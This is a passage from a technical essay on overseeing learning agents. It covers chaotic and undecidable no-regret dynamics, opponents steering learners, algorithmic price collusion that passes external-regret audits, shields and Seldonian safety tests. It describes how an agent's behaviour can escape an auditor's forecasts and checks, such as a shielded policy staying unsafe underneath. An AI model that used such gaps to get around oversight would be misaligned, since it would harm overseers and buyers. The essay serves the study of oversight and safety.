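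The update formulas show why the average can settle while the policy doesn't. Each round changes the kicker's log-odds $y_t$ by $-\eta(2p_t - 1)$. Adding up $T$ rounds shows that the goalkeeper's average $p$ differs from 1/2 by exactly $|y_{T+1} - y_1|/(2\eta T)$. The average therefore approaches 1/2 if the log-odds grow more slowly than $T$, and in this game they grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves a similar result for gradient descent, another standard learning rule. In games like this one, its average regret approaches zero even with a constant learning rate.

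The policies spiral outward because the players learn in steps. Near the equilibrium, each update moves the pair $(x, y)$ at a right angle to the line from it to the equilibrium, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. The distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/4}$ per round, or about 5.8% with $\beta = 1/2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ it grows by only about 0.1% per round, which compounds to 17% per full turn. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) explains that in the continuous-time version, where the steps are infinitely small, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

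Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward movement happens in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. It also happens when the players use different or decreasing learning rates.

Real players see each other's actions rather than their probabilities, which makes the policies even more extreme. If both players start at the equilibrium and learn from each other's probabilities, they stay there forever. If they learn from actual kicks and dives, the goalkeeper's probability of diving right moves to 1/3 or 2/3 after the first round. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that players who apply multiplicative weights to observed actions eventually spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. An auditor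 who arrives late in the run will almost certainly find a goalkeeper that nearly always dives to one side.

Predictions of average play also depend on the game staying the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies payoffs that vary in a regular cycle, as demand does over a day. When payoffs vary this way, average play can fail to converge to the equilibrium even if the equilibrium never changes.

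### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, study this by following a small region of possible starting points and measuring how its volume changes. In the penalty game, one update multiplies the area of such a region, measured in log-odds, by

$$1 + 4\eta^2\, p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

At the equilibrium with $\beta = 1/2$, this is 1.12, so the region grows about tenfold over twenty rounds nearby. An overseer who knows the rule exactly but the starting point only approximately becomes less certain of the policies over time.

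Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights expands volumes in this way in zero-sum games generally, apart from trivial ones. So an overseer can't rely on play to stay in any "good" region of policies that excludes those close to the extremes. Every starting point in the region has another arbitrarily close to it from which play eventually leaves.

In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found cycles and chaos in games with only two actions per player. They studied a family of learning rules in which players can gradually forget old payoffs. Play failed to settle when the players adapted quickly and their best responses ran in a circle, as in the penalty game. But the chaos was close to a regular oscillation, so an observer could still guess part of the pattern.

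With more actions, guessing becomes much harder. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two learners in randomly generated games with 50 actions each. Each action had a score $Q$, which the learner updated by

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \text{payoff},$$

and the learner played each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. (Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the learner responds to scores.) With $\alpha = 0$ the learner remembers everything equally, as in multiplicative weights.

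In some games the policies settled, and in others they entered cycles or chaos. In the most complex cases, an action could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for a long time and then suddenly become very likely. No feasible amount of sampling during that time would reveal the action to an auditor. Galla and Farmer also argue that past data can't help much in such cases, because forecasting from it requires earlier situations similar to the present one, and these almost never exist when the chaos has many dimensions.

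However, they could predict whether play was likely to be stable. Play was usually stable when the players had short memories and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. It was usually unstable when the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. An overseer who knows the rule and the approximate structure of the game may therefore be able to tell that chaos is likely, but not what the agent will do next month.

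### A rule that can follow almost any path

One might hope that low regret at least excludes the wildest paths. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, showed that it doesn't. They studied replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, in which the probability $x_i$ of action $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\bigl[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\bigr].$$

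Here $A$ is the table of payoffs, so an action's probability grows when its payoff is above the current average. Under this rule, average regret always approaches zero over time. Yet Andrade and colleagues proved that, with a suitable choice of payoffs, the rule can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired. They built a game in which the learners trace the butterfly-shaped path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

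The same researchers went further in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022). They constructed a game in which replicator dynamics can carry out any computation that a computer can. The construction has four steps:

1. Start from a known system of polynomial differential equations in 18 variables that can simulate any computer program. The starting point encodes the program and its input, and the path enters a particular region exactly when the program stops with a particular output.
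2. Shift the system so that all the variables stay positive, and add a term that pulls nearby paths back to the surface on which the computation happens.
3. Rewrite the equations in a form that ecologists use for competing species, where each population changes at a rate proportional to its own size.
4. Convert the populations into the probabilities of actions in a game, using a transformation that preserves the paths exactly.

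No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Since stopping now corresponds to entering a region of policies, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point of this game, whether play will ever enter a given region. Abel and colleagues had shown that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent ever settles. In this game, the question is undecidable even though the learning rule is one short formula that the overseer knows exactly.

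The result concerns only specially built games. The best upper bound on the number of actions these games need is about $10^{17}$, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do. They also stress that particular games and rules may be decidable. The theorem is only about whether something *ever* happens, so an overseer who cares only about the next year could in principle simulate that year, given exact knowledge of the starting point and of everything that affects the players.

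The proof also depends on continuous time. Multiplicative weights moves in steps, and its errors relative to the continuous version can grow exponentially. Andrade and colleagues showed only that, for any fixed limit on the length of a computation, multiplicative weights with small enough steps can simulate every program that finishes within the limit. Whether it can simulate computations of unlimited length appears to be still open.

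### Players who try to predict each other

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. This applies even to players more sophisticated than those following simple rules like multiplicative weights, which ignore the opponent's reasoning.

Suppose the goalkeeper and the kicker each forecast how likely the other is to choose each side, then choose the best response. Each knows its own payoffs exactly but not the other's, which vary slightly from player to player. If the kicker expects the goalkeeper to dive right with probability 0.127, for example, it will randomize only if its payoffs make the two shots exactly equally good. Only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of kicks, so if payoffs are drawn from a continuous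 range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. Each player therefore chooses a side with certainty. If both predicted this correctly, the player about to lose would switch sides, so at least one forecast must be wrong.

This argument applies to players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also applies to players who plan ahead, provided the game is close to a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. In these games, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and a positive fraction of the forecasts are substantially wrong.

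An overseer is outside the game, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Foster and Young point out that an observer may still see regular averages. An overseer that knows both rules and has seen every kick can compute the next policies exactly, since its forecasts don't affect the players. But if it published the forecasts, the players could respond, and it would face the same problem as the players.

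### When the policies settle

A small change to a rule can make the policies themselves converge. *Optimistic* multiplicative weights uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Its update replaces the last round's payoffs with twice those payoffs minus the payoffs of the round before. If both players do this in the penalty game with $\beta = 1/2$, their distance from the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 7% per round, whereas it grew by about 6% under the standard rule. After 42 rounds from the same start, the goalkeeper is within one percentage point of an even split.

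Orabona (2026) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that the optimistic rule converges in a broad class of problems, including all two-player zero-sum games, if the learning rate is constant and small enough. But convergence can be very slow. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) found that the delay occurs when some action has a very small probability $\delta$ at equilibrium. Policies then spend long periods near the extremes, where each update brings them only slightly closer to the equilibrium. Convergence time grows roughly like $e^{1/\delta}$, which is about 7 for $\delta = 1/2$ but 22,000 for $\delta = 1/10$. The rule's average play converges much faster, with an error proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ updates, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*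 (2025).

Convergence also depends on the opponent's rule. If the goalkeeper uses the optimistic rule but the kicker uses the standard one, the distance from the equilibrium still grows by about 0.9% per round. An auditor who examined only the goalkeeper's rule could not tell whether its policy would settle.

The path of behaviour also depends on the game. Cheung and Piliouras found that in coordination games, where both players want the same outcome, the optimistic rule expands volumes and is chaotic, while the standard rule shrinks them. Play can still be unstable when volumes shrink, because a region can lose volume while stretching in one direction. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that convergence results typically cover only special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, games where one player has only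 two actions, and potential games, in which a single function records every player's gain from changing its action. No known rule is both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, and they conjecture that none exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

Even in a favourable class of games, a learning rule can fail by reacting too strongly. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) found chaos in a simple potential game where a large population chooses between two resources. Giving less weight to old outcomes could remove the chaos, so a designer may be able to make an agent more predictable in this way.

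The most useful property for an overseer is contraction. An update $F$ is contractive if there is a number $c < 1$ such that

$$\|F(z) - F(z')\| \le c\,\|z - z'\|$$

for any two states $z$ and $z'$. Different starting points then come together. With $c = 0.99$, a thousand updates reduce any initial difference to less than 0.005% of its size. An overseer who doesn't know the starting point can still predict where the system will end up, and one well-tested copy is a good guide to the others if they face the same conditions.

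Few rules are exactly contractive. Arefizadeh and Etesami (2023), in *Robustness of Dynamics in Games*, split a rule into a contractive part and a remainder, and use the contractive part to estimate where play ends up. For example, if the remainder moves the state by at most 0.01 per update and the contraction factor is $c = 0.9$, the state ends up within $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$ of the point the contractive part alone would lead to.

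The word also has a related meaning for games. Let $F(x)$ now be the payoffs of the actions when a population plays them in proportions $x$. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, call a game strictly contractive if

$$(x - y)^\top\bigl(F(x) - F(y)\bigr) < 0$$

for any two different proportions $x$ and $y$. This means that actions become less attractive as more of the population adopts them. They proved that in continuous time, any rule whose total regret stays below a constant converges to the unique equilibrium of such a game. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of rules by showing that the paths from different starting points come together.

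In this example, low regret is enough to keep behaviour near equilibrium in most rounds. A navigation program sends a share $s$ of drivers down one road and the rest down another, and the travel time on each road equals its share of the drivers. If $s = 1/2 + e$, the program's regret relative to an even split is $2e^2$ in that round, so every round away from the even split, which is the equilibrium, adds to the regret. With two actions and a million rounds, the standard bound on external regret is 589. A round in which the split is off by more than 10 percentage points adds more than 0.02, so there can be at most about 29,450 such rounds, or 3% of the total. In the penalty game, the goalkeeper's regret relative to an even split is positive in some rounds and negative in others, so it can cancel out across rounds while the policies swing widely.

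### What the overseer has to observe

An overseer who knows the rule and its regret bound can work out a minimum for the agent's average payoff. If the overseer also knows the game and the other players' rules, they may be able to predict average play, say whether chaos is likely, or prove that the policies converge. But they usually have to look at the running agent to find out which policy it is using now or when its policy will next become extreme.

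For a simple rule like the goalkeeper's, measuring the agent's state can be easy because the overseer only has to read one number. Forecasting further ahead is difficult if the system is chaotic. When errors double every ten rounds, measuring the state ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 33 rounds, so frequent readings are usually better than a few very precise ones.

A proof of convergence can reduce the need for readings, but only if its assumptions about the other players hold. An auditor can inspect a shop's pricing program, but usually cannot inspect the programs of the shop's rivals or stop them from changing.

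## How opponents can steer a learner without breaking its guarantee

An auditor usually can't control what an agent's rivals do. A rival that knows roughly how the agent learns may choose its actions to influence what the agent learns now and profit from it later, and the agent's regret bound can still hold throughout.

### Switching partway through

Many learning rules favour whichever action has the best record so far. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call such rules mean-based. Let $\sigma_t(a)$ be the total payoff that action $a$ would have brought in the first $t$ of $T$ rounds. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if it plays $a$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever some other action $b$ has

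$$\sigma_t(a) < \sigma_t(b) - \gamma T.$$

A learner is mean-based if its $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 both qualify. With ten actions, a million rounds and the tuned learning rate, multiplicative weights has a $\gamma$ of about 0.0015, so once an action's total is about 1,500 below the highest total, the agent plays it at most 0.15% of the time.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a small game in which an opponent can exploit this. In each cell below, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second. (The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks with $T$ in the original.)

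| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't achieve this by committing to a fixed mix of actions. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, no response by the learner gives the opponent more than 0 on average. The opponent's *Stackelberg value*, which is the most it can earn by committing to a mix in advance when the learner plays its best response, is therefore 0 in this game.

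Now suppose the opponent plays Top for the first half of a million rounds and Bottom for the second half.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner's action with the highest total | Opponent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500,000 | Top | Left | 0 |
| 500,001 to 550,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 |
| 550,001 to 1,000,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 |

In the first half, Left reaches a total of 50,000 while Middle falls to −500,000. In the second half, Left drops by 1 per round and loses its lead after 50,000 rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but needs the entire second half to return to zero. Right therefore has the highest total for the last 450,000 rounds, although Middle has a higher payoff in every one of them.

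Against multiplicative weights with the tuned learning rate, the opponent earns about 0.89 per round in expectation. The learner earns about −270 in total, while the best fixed action would have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is about 270. This is within the bound, which is 1,482 with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1, so the guarantee holds even though the opponent controls how the game goes.

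Restarting the rule every 10,000 rounds helped against long runs of failures, but it doesn't help much here. An opponent that knows when the restarts happen can play Top and then Bottom within each block and still earn about 0.79 per round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a related failure in a version of gradient ascent that has low external regret on every interval of rounds. In one game with three actions per player, an opponent earns 1/2 per round against it, although the opponent's Stackelberg value is only 1/3.

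The same weakness appears in auctions. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can give items away early to encourage high bids, then charge high prices and collect nearly everything the items were worth to the buyer.

### A cap on what steering can add

Low swap regret removes the advantage of switching. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing a learner with no swap regret earns at most its Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that vanishes as the run gets longer. The proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action:

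1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, and work out the opponent's average mix of actions in those rounds.
2. If $b$ is not a best response to that mix, the learner would have gained by replacing $b$ throughout. Low swap regret means that there can be few such rounds.
3. If $b$ is a best response to that mix, the opponent's average payoff in those rounds can't exceed its Stackelberg value, because it could have committed to the same mix in advance.

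In the game above, the rounds in which the learner played Right fail the second step. The learner would have earned about 445,000 more by playing Middle in those rounds, so its swap regret is about 0.45 per round.

By committing to the right mixed strategy, the opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any learner with no external regret. This requires a mild condition on the game, which almost all games meet.

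Some agents have this protection without aiming for low swap regret. If a learner has only two actions, the gain from exchanging them is the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, so low external regret implies low swap regret. For the goalkeeper program over a million kicks, the external bound of 589 gives a swap bound of 1,178. Low external regret is also enough to enforce the cap in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The goalkeeper program meets both conditions, which gives its overseer two reasons not to worry about a scheming kicker. A shop's pricing program meets neither if it has dozens of possible prices and a rival that can gain along with it.

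The cap applies only to what an opponent gains *beyond* committing in advance. In some markets, commitment alone does a lot of damage.

### Two routes to high prices

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study two sellers with no costs and $k$ possible prices up to 1. Buyers choose the cheaper product and will pay up to 1, so a monopolist would charge 1. With 100 price levels, equilibrium prices are at most 0.02. One seller uses a learning rule with no external regret. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever has happened before.

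Suppose the non-reactive seller picks its price uniformly at random. The learner sells whenever its price $p$ is lower, which happens with probability about $1-p$, so it learns to charge about 0.50 and earns about 0.25 per round. The non-reactive seller makes the sale when its price is below 0.50, and earns about 0.125 per round. The average price paid is then about 0.375, far above 0.02.

The non-reactive seller can do better with a more careful distribution of prices. Suppose there are very many price levels and, for every $p$ between some number $c$ and 1, the non-reactive seller charges more than $p$ with probability $c/p$. Any price in that range then earns the learner $p \times c/p = c$. Slightly raising the probability of the top price makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The non-reactive seller then wins whenever it charges less, which earns it $c \ln(1/c)$ per round. This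 is largest at $c = 1/e$, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure numerically for every number of price levels they tried, up to 200. Their general proof guarantees only that prices stay above some small fraction of the monopoly price, but it covers every no-regret learner and any rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They also proved that the learner shares in the gains. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. The swap-regret cap still limits the non-reactive seller to its Stackelberg value, but that value is high, so buyers pay high prices.

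*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* matters for regulation because economists have usually thought that collusion requires a threat of punishment, and a seller that never reacts can't make one.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* contains the stronger example mentioned earlier, in which both sellers have vanishing external regret. The sellers have no costs, and their relevant prices are 1, 2 and 3. Leaving out tiny terms that break ties, their payoffs per round are:

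| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.87, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

At equilibrium, both sellers charge 2. Suppose instead that Seller 1 charges 1 for a million rounds and then 3 for another 1.1 million, while Seller 2 uses a mean-based rule. In the first phase, Seller 2 learns to charge 1. The total it would have earned by charging 3 is almost as high, while the total for 2 falls 85,000 behind. When Seller 1 switches to 3, a price of 3 soon has the highest total for Seller 2. A price of 2 would now earn 0.075 more per round, but it would need about 1.13 million rounds to catch up, and the second phase lasts only 1.1 million.

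Both sellers therefore charge 3 for about half of the run. Seller 1 averages 1.26 per round instead of 1.23, and Seller 2 averages 0.79 instead of 0.77. Neither could have earned more with any single fixed price. Over the whole run, buyers pay only slightly more, 2.05 on average instead of 2, because prices were low in the first phase. The example proves that both sellers can pass a test of external regret, but not that the harm would be large.

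The two results differ in which regret tests would catch the steering seller. In the first, any test would, because the non-reactive seller has a great deal of regret. Once the learner charges almost 1, this seller could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less, but it earns only 0.37. In the second, the steering seller has no external regret, but it would have earned 0.155 more per round by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, so catching it requires a test of swap regret.

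*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* answers the first result on these grounds. A seller can steer a rival with no swap regret towards high prices, but the steering seller would then fail the regulator's audit. Both sellers can't have low swap regret and keep prices above the competitive level. (This assumes that the regulator knows their costs well enough.)

Low swap regret therefore protects buyers only if the regulator requires it of every seller. An overseer who audits one shop's learning rule and finds a perfect proof of low swap regret can't conclude that the shop's prices will be competitive, and neither can a developer who certifies only its own agent. A regulator with authority over the whole market can conclude much more from the same proof.

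A weaker requirement on everyone might be enough in simple markets. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if both sellers in their model use suitable mean-based rules, prices eventually become competitive. But the proof's bound on the number of rounds includes a factor of $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of price levels. With 20 levels, that factor is about $10^{78}$. Prices may converge much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence within any real deployment.

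### What disclosing the rule costs

An overseer has to see a rule to audit it. A developer may worry that rivals will see it too and ask the overseer to keep it secret. Secrecy offers limited protection because an opponent rarely needs the code to steer the learner.

The plan of playing Top and then Bottom works against every mean-based learner, whichever rule it uses. Deng and colleagues note that an opponent can predict such a learner's next action from the total payoffs of its actions, and anyone who knows the game and has watched the play can add these up. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the auction result to several buyers, with a seller who knows only that the buyers are mean-based. Many standard rules are mean-based, so an opponent could guess that a learner is too.

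Hiding the learner's payoffs may protect it more than hiding its rule, because the opponent in the game above needs the payoffs to time its switch. But according to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), an opponent that doesn't know the payoffs can still find its best commitment by playing against any no-regret learner, though this may take exponentially many rounds. In one game, the search is fast against learners with no swap regret, even though they resist steering, and exponentially slow against mean-based learners.

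If a developer fully discloses a deterministic rule, an opponent can simulate it and, as Fikioris and colleagues point out, win every round of matching pennies. A developer can publish the code of a randomized rule as long as the random draws stay secret, because the regret bounds, and therefore the swap-regret cap, hold even if the opponent knows the current probabilities. If a developer says that publishing the rule would make it unsafe, the overseer should suspect that the guarantee does not cover opponents who plan ahead.

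*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that no efficient algorithm can find an opponent's best plan against such learners in every game, even if the opponent knows the learning rule. This gives some protection in large, complicated games. However, an opponent only needs a profitable plan, and in the small games above it can find one by hand.

### Rules that resist steering

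Researchers have also looked for rules that are good choices even when the opponent knows them. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well for the learner against every type of opponent and better against some. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) proves that every rule with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal. In some games, multiplicative weights is not. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), it therefore can't be the best rule to commit to in those games, whatever the learner believes about its opponent's payoffs.

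Pareto-optimality is a weak recommendation for a learning rule. Infinitely many no-regret rules are Pareto-optimal, and one can construct them by starting with a no-swap-regret rule and adding outcomes that the learner and its opponent agree to reach. If both are sellers, the outcomes they agree on could hurt buyers.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) uses a property closer to what an overseer wants. A learning rule is *non-manipulable* if an opponent, whatever its payoffs, can earn essentially no more by adapting over time than by repeating one fixed mix of actions. For a single learner, the no-regret rules with this property are exactly those with no swap regret.

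The results change when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value. Steering can also become possible again. Collina and colleagues consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than they do. The owner may still be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if every seller's rule has no swap regret, so requiring low swap regret of all the sellers does not guarantee that they are protected from the owner.

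Collina and colleagues designed rules that do protect the group. In every round, all the sellers compute the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game based on the owner's past actions, and each plays its own part. This takes a lot of computation. Collina and colleagues proved that no efficient method can work in every game unless approximate Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently, which most researchers doubt. The sellers must also know one another's payoffs, which competitors are usually reluctant to share. The joint protection depends on every seller taking part, but if one abandons the scheme, an extended version still guarantees each of the others low swap regret.

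An advertiser with a fixed campaign budget has to decide whether to bid now or save its money, and Fikioris and colleagues note that no learner with such a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent. A proof of low swap regret that ignores the budget doesn't apply to such an agent. They designed a rule that never exceeds the budget and limits an adaptive opponent to what it could earn by committing to a strategy in advance, plus an error that grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. If the opponent has its own budget, that commitment may have two phases instead of one. The learner forecasts the reward and cost of its actions, then chooses the best mix it can afford. Its forecasts must be accurate on average for each response it makes, so that an opponent can't exploit consistent errors.

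This rule has low regret only while the opponent keeps to a fixed mix or changes it a few times. Without budgets, low swap regret guarantees both good performance and resistance to steering, but with budgets an overseer has to check the two separately. The budgeted rule also has to randomize. For second-price auctions, though, the same researchers found earlier that a deterministic one-line rule resists steering under a mild assumption about the bidders' values. That rule raises bids after underspending and lowers them after overspending.

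## Constraints that every update must preserve

An agent can have low regret and resist steering but still fail in individual cases. An overseer who can't accept even one failure of a particular kind needs the agent to have a property that every update preserves.

An invariant is such a property. With $z$ for the agent's state and $U$ for its update function, as before, a set of states $I$ is invariant if

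1. the starting state $z_0$ is in $I$, and
2. whenever $z$ is in $I$, the updated state $U(z, x, y, r)$ is also in $I$, for every input $x$, output $y$ and feedback $r$ that the agent could meet.

The starting state is in $I$, so the next state is too, and so is the one after that. By induction, the agent never leaves $I$. The argument doesn't predict which policy the agent will use, so it works even for a rule whose path is chaotic. (A contractive rule has simple invariants, since it never moves the state further from the point it converges to.)

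A property can be true today without being invariant. A water tank one litre short of full isn't overflowing, but it soon will be if its inlet valve has to stay open. To prove by induction that a desired property always holds, a designer usually has to find a stricter property that implies it and that every step preserves.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its surroundings and lets only safe actions through. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show how to build one for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each change.

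The designer builds the shield before the agent learns anything:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a diagram of states that includes an error state for any history that breaks the rule.
2. Write a second automaton for everything the surroundings might do, which here means the possible water flows.
3. Combine the two into a game. The surroundings choose the flows, and the controller chooses the valve setting.
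4. Find the winning region, which contains every position from which the controller can avoid the error state forever.
5. In each position, allow only the actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the surroundings do next.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would take the level from 94 litres to 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

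The induction needs the stricter property of being in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that the agent can't break the safety rule unless the environment first does something the second automaton excludes. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the agent couldn't reliably avoid a violation after taking it.

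A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe choices after the agent makes them. With replacement, the agent's own policy may stay unsafe. If the agent credits its blocked choice with the reward the replacement earned, it has no reason to stop making that choice. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and an auditor who tested the policy without it could find dangerous behaviour that the shield blocks in normal use.

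In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance.

A shield makes the learning rule almost irrelevant to the property it protects. The agent's weights, notes and tools can all change, and the proof still holds as long as every action passes through the shield. The overseer has to verify the shield and make sure the agent can't bypass it, which is much easier than verifying everything the agent might learn.

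The proof's weak point is its model of the surroundings. Step 3 counts any position in which the surroundings have violated this model as a win for the controller, so the proof guarantees nothing from then on. For example, if a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 102.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world. This works because the simulator's code contains the world's rules, but no such code exists for a warehouse or a customer. The tool also handles worlds that involve chance. On a slippery floor beside lava, every action may carry some risk, so the user sets a risk threshold, and the shield limits the probability of disaster rather than ruling it out.

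### Testing each candidate before adoption

If nobody can model the surroundings well enough to build a shield, a designer can test each new policy on data before the agent adopts it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms that do this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ must then satisfy

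$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Their algorithms work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate how bad the candidate's behaviour could plausibly be.
4. Adopt the candidate if even that figure is acceptable. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer there than it really is.

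For example, suppose at most 5% of outcomes may be bad, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the candidate has 2% bad outcomes in the test data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for step 3, adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ test cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be 5.9% and the algorithm rejects the candidate. With 2,000 cases, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the candidate passes.

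Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. *AI Safety*, the same group's plain-language account from UMass, reports a gap of about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within the user's limit of 0.05, and they always found a solution at the 95% confidence level.

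The group also simulated a person with type 1 diabetes who uses a program to calculate insulin doses before meals. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not increase low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did increase it, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements using one to five months of data.

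This kind of guarantee is weaker than a shield's. It limits an average, such as the frequency of low blood sugar, so individual bad days can still occur. Some of the algorithms use approximations for convenience, so the stated probability is approximate too. The test also doesn't apply to the policy already in use. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, proposes returning to that policy whenever the algorithm finds no solution, and notes that an algorithm that never finds one is trivially Seldonian. An overseer therefore has to audit the first policy separately, as the induction requires, and can't infer from the guarantee that the agent will ever improve.

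### Errors that add up

The probability $\delta$ applies to a single run of the algorithm, but a learning agent may face the test thousands of times. Suppose a developer proposes an update every five hours, or about 1,752 a year, and each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If every candidate were bad, about 88 would pass in a year. If only 2% were bad, fewer than two would pass. The overseer usually doesn't know in advance what percentage of candidates are bad.

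To keep the chance of even one bad pass in the year below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the updates, which gives each test a false-pass rate of about 0.003%. The number of test cases needed grows much more slowly than this rate shrinks, because the safety margin depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. In the example above, a margin of 3 percentage points takes about 1,660 test cases at the 5% level and 5,800 at the 0.003% level.

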